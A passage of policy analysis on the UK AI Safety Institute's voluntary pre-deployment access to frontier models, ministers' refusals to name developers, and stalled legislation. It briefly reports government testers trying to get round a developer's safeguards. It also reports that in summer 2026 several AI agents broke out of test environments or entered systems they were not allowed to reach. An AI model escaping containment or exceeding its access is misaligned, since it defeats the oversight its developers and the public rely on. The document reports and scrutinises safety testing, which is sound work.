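These cases are exceptions, as developers have often cooperated with the Institute. Narayan (2025) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament on 28 October 2025, that the Institute had tested over 30 models from leading companies since November 2023, both before and after deployment, in voluntary collaboration with the developers.

The Institute tested thirty models in two years, so the Bletchley testing agreement was not an empty gesture. But Narayan did not say how many of the tests took place before release, which was the committee's concern. Testing a public model requires no special cooperation from the developer. The total also does not show how many frontier models the Institute wanted to test before release but could not.

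Better evidence that the Institute had early access comes from Anthropic, which said in September 2025 that government researchers had worked with its systems at several stages of development. According to Ticong, they had non-public versions of the models and internal security information, and they tried to get round early safeguards before launch. Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings. Jack Clark had called this sort of testing very difficult to implement seventeen months earlier, but it was evidently possible once the company wanted to do it.

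The cooperation continued into 2026, when the Institute evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, the first of the Mythos models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the Institute's pre-deployment tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities.

### What access depends on

Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, called the Institute's reliance on developers' goodwill a "system of patronage". Developers have often given the Institute access voluntarily, but none has done so consistently. Politico presented Google DeepMind as the most cooperative developer in 2024, but the next year the company was late to share a major model. Anthropic, reportedly a holdout at first, became a close partner but then withheld Mythos 5.1.

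Developers also control the release schedule, so they can leave too little time for a useful test without refusing access. Google DeepMind shared Gemini 2.5 Pro too late for the Institute to influence its release. An American review could also leave the Institute too little time if it comes first and the launch date does not move.

The developer's home government may matter most. Clegg said in 2024 that Meta would deal mainly with the American institute, and two years later the White House tried to put American testing first for OpenAI and Anthropic as well. An American test does not fully replace a British one. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said after the Mythos 5.1 report that the British institute had more overall capacity than its US counterpart. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a think tank, called it "unserious" for any British AI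 strategy to rely on the Institute beyond the next two years.

That forecast may prove too gloomy, since the White House changed its mind in under three weeks. But that was an American decision, and Britain had no law that would have required American developers to share their models in the meantime.

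## The request to name models and developers, and the government's answer

The committee ended Chapter 6 with seven requests to the government. It asked which models the Institute had tested before release, what the tests involved, what the results were, whether developers changed their models as a result, and whether any developer had declined to make a change. It also asked which models the Institute had been unable to access and why, and which developers had refused access and how they justified it.

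Some of the requested information would have been easy to provide. The Institute knew which models it had tested and what it had found, and could have published a summary once each model was released. It would have been harder to say whether developers had refused changes the Institute recommended, because the answer might have embarrassed a company with a product already on the market. That answer would also have been the most revealing, because the Institute could not block a release and its influence depended on how developers responded to advice they disliked.

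UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance* carried a statement, part of which Computer Weekly attributed to Greg Clark, calling on the next government to name any developers "who do not submit their models" for testing. The report asked only for the names of developers that had refused. The statement's wording would also cover developers that the Institute had never approached, which matters because the Institute had said it could not evaluate every model.

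### The response of January 2025

After the general election, responding to the committee's questions fell to the new Labour government. The successor Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the government's reply on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the report came out.

Whittaker, in *Governance of AI*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, wrote that ministers had responded to each of the report's 62 recommendations. They said the Institute was still working with multiple developers and with other countries' safety institutes, but that they could not publish many of the details, which were commercially sensitive. Whittaker does not mention a list of models or any developer that had refused access. Neither do two other legal summaries, Wiggin's *Governance of AI* and SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*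 (2025).

The government said "many of the details" were commercially sensitive, which is a reasonable ground for withholding some of what the MPs wanted, but not all of it. Ministers could have said how many unreleased models the Institute had requested and how many it had received without revealing anything about a product. They also had little political reason to protect the Bletchley testing agreement, which was Rishi Sunak's. They were probably more worried about upsetting developers than about embarrassing the previous government.

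According to Wiggin's summary, the government said that work was continuing to secure access agreements with frontier developers for testing before and after deployment. This is the closest it came to answering the question about missing models. At least some of those agreements were apparently unfinished fourteen months after Bletchley.

Ministers promised to put the Institute on a statutory footing, meaning a basis in an Act of Parliament. Their stated purpose was to strengthen its "role leading voluntary collaboration with AI developers". They seem to have had in mind an Act that gave the Institute no powers of compulsion, so developers could still have refused it access. The Act would, however, have made the Institute harder for a later government to abolish.

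### "Running commentary"

In January 2026, an MP asked more narrowly whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the Institute access to their latest models before deployment, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan, the AI minister, replied on 14 January that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models the Institute was testing or could access, citing commercial and security sensitivities. Narayan added that the Institute aimed to publish results where possible.

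The question was about models that the four companies had already released, so an answer would not have revealed a forthcoming product. Narayan used the same words on 5 March in reply to another question, about what information the government held on the Institute's assessment of Grok, xAI's chatbot. In *Grok*, Narayan (2026) said only that the Institute worked with leading developers to measure capabilities and recommend ways to reduce risks.

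Ministers have not applied this policy consistently. In another written answer, Narayan named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies whose models the Institute had tested. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told MPs in May 2026 that the Institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including with Anthropic on Mythos, though "engaged" is a looser word than "tested". In September the Cabinet Office volunteered that the Institute had tested GPT-6 Astra.

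Each of these disclosures may have a good explanation, such as a developer's consent. But together they mean that ministers mostly tell Parliament about the tests that went ahead. Such a record cannot show how often the Institute failed to get access to a model, which is what the committee wanted to find out.

### What is public anyway

Much of what the public knows about the testing comes from the Institute and the developers. The Institute did not name the five models in its first results, and Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that it was unknown whether the Institute had access to the developers' latest versions. Officials later said the Institute had tested 16 models in its first year, including one from OpenAI, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*.

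The Institute became more open in late 2024, when it and its American counterpart published reports on their pre-deployment tests of two named models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both reports came out before the government's response, so part of the answer to the committee was already public when ministers cited commercial sensitivity. The reports also show that a developer can agree to let a government publish test results for a named product.

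The Institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, is a more recent example. It named the model, described how the Institute had tested the model's cyber skills and gave the results. That covers three of the committee's requests, but only for one model and one kind of risk. The table compares this evaluation with what is public about frontier models in general.

| What the committee asked for | Mythos Preview evaluation | Frontier models in general |
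|---|---|---|
| Models tested before release | Yes | Some named, but no full list |
| Nature of the tests | Yes, for cyber skills | Only where the Institute has published a report |
| Summary of findings | Yes, for cyber skills | Some reports on named models, plus overall trends |
| Changes developers made | No | General claims, with few details |
| Changes developers declined to make | No | No official account |
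| Models the Institute could not get, and why | Not applicable | Mythos 5.1 acknowledged after press reports, without a full explanation |
| Developers that refused, and their reasons | Not applicable | No official list |

Ministers have offered little evidence that developers change their models in response to the Institute's findings. Narayan wrote that the findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment", but gave no example. Anthropic has said it changed its defences after government testing, which makes the claim believable for at least one company. That account does not show how often developers act on the Institute's findings, or whether the changes they make are the important ones.

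### Whether the government should name them

The case for secrecy is strongest before a launch. A developer that gives the government access to an unreleased model is trusting it with a valuable secret, and rivals could learn something just from knowing that a test is under way. This is a reason to delay disclosure until the product is on sale, but it does not explain the refusals of January and March 2026.

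Security is a better reason for keeping some things private permanently. A full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help anyone trying to do the same, and developers may need months to fix a weakness. The Institute already handles this by giving the details to the developer and publishing only the scores. A model's name and the date testers received it would be of little use to an attacker.

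Ministers should worry most about losing developers' cooperation. The Institute has no legal right of access to models, so a developer that expects public criticism could stop taking part, or share models only when it was confident of a good result. There is little evidence that this would happen. Politico named Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 as companies that had not given access, and both later let the Institute test models before release. But a company may react more strongly to being named by a government partner that has seen its unreleased products than to being named by a newspaper.

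On the other hand, Parliament cannot judge a voluntary arrangement without knowing which developers take part. Ministers have repeatedly cited the Institute's access as a reason for confidence in the current approach, so they are asking MPs to rely on information they will not show them. Secrecy also means developers have little to lose by refusing access. They face no legal penalty for withholding a model, and no embarrassment unless a journalist finds out. In all three known disputes over access, the public learned of the problem from the press, not the government.

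Naming developers would be unfair without a clear definition of refusal. Google DeepMind shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the Institute, but only after its release, and Anthropic may have withheld Mythos 5.1 under pressure from Washington. A list headed "refused" would put both in the same category as a company that had never replied to the Institute's emails.

A simple register would avoid much of this difficulty. After each major model is launched, the government could publish the dates when the Institute asked for access, when it got access and when the model was released. Readers could then see whether a test was late or missing, and the developer could add its explanation. Anything more sensitive could go to MPs in private. Parliament already has a committee that examines the work of the intelligence agencies and publishes reports with the secret parts removed.

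Cases where a developer declined a suggested change would still be a problem. Testers can be wrong, and the developer may have a better solution, so publishing every disagreement could mislead people and make testers more cautious. But if a developer released a model despite a serious warning from the Institute, there seems to be little reason not to tell Parliament.

### The promised law

A law requiring developers to provide their models could have made much of this argument unnecessary. Labour had promised legislation in its manifesto and again in the King's Speech of July 2024. In their January 2025 response, ministers said they would consult shortly on "highly targeted" legislation to put binding requirements on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems". Whittaker expected the consultation that spring.

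In a February 2025 statement on the UK Parliament's website, a minister repeated the pledge and said the law would build on the Seoul commitments and strengthen the Institute's role. None of these promises specified that developers would have to hand over unreleased models. In July, Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, was asked directly about mandatory pre-deployment testing and replied that the government "will bring forward AI legislation".

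By the autumn, ministers were answering differently. When a parliamentary question in October 2025 asked about the likely effect of mandatory testing, Narayan described the Institute's voluntary work and did not mention a bill. A minister went further in a House of Lords debate in January 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). The minister credited close collaboration with developers for the Institute's testing and said, "we think this is the best way to proceed".

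In the summer of 2026, several AI agents broke out of their test environments or reached real systems they were not supposed to enter. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chaired the successor committee, wrote to Narayan asking whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), also raised a conflict of interest involving Matt Clifford, the 2024 committee's main witness on the Bletchley testing agreement. Clifford had taken a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI.

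Three days later, in *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) gave Parliament the government's view of the incidents. He announced no law on frontier models and no new powers for the Institute. He pointed to £115 million for two programmes, on AI biosecurity and on responding to incidents involving AI agents, and to a cyber security bill that would place duties on critical services such as hospitals and power companies. Those measures may limit the damage from a dangerous model, but they do not help the Institute examine one before its release.

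The Guardian reported that month that the plans for an AI bill had lapsed, but ministers avoided ruling one out. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This was less definite than the government's position twenty months earlier.

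### The MPs' report of November 2026

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee returned to the question in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. Seven of the committee's eleven members, including Byrne, are Labour MPs, so the report was not simply an opposition attack.

The MPs called the Institute's work "invaluable" but identified ten gaps in the British framework for AI safety, including the "lack of statutory powers for model access". They warned that goodwill alone cannot ensure that the Institute sees new models before launch, that companies disclose incidents, or that anyone acts when the Institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The 2024 committee had raised the same kind of disagreement when it asked which changes developers had declined to make.

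In 2024 the MPs wanted to find out whether voluntary access was working. Their successors on Byrne's committee treated its weakness as established and asked for each gap to be closed, including through targeted legislation. They also wanted evidence of safety before release and powers to restrict or halt a deployment, which would go much further than access.

An access law would have limits, which the MPs partly acknowledged. Most leading developers are based in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could still make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain, but a developer might then launch there late or not at all. If the White House again asked American companies to hold models back, a British duty to share them would conflict with that request. The duty might strengthen Britain's negotiating position, but it would not ensure that the Institute received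 the model.

The government's formal reply is due in January 2027 if ministers keep to the usual two months. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave an early indication of its thinking when he appeared before MPs on 30 November. Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham quoted a letter in which the Institute said it believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He proposed four principles: human control, transparency about risks, independent verification, and using AI for good.

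Two of these principles bear on the committee's earlier requests. Under the transparency principle, developers would tell governments and the public what they know about risks and report incidents quickly. Under the independent verification principle, outside experts would check whether developers were managing the risks, and might work inside the companies, which would be closer access than the Institute has usually had. But Burnham offered the principles as the start of an international conversation before Britain's presidency of the G20, and did not say that developers would have a legal duty to follow them.

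Byrne welcomed the principles and asked whether developers would accept them. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered that he had spoken directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry now thought intervention was needed. The day after the hearing, Khan reported in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026) that the government had still not committed to new AI laws.
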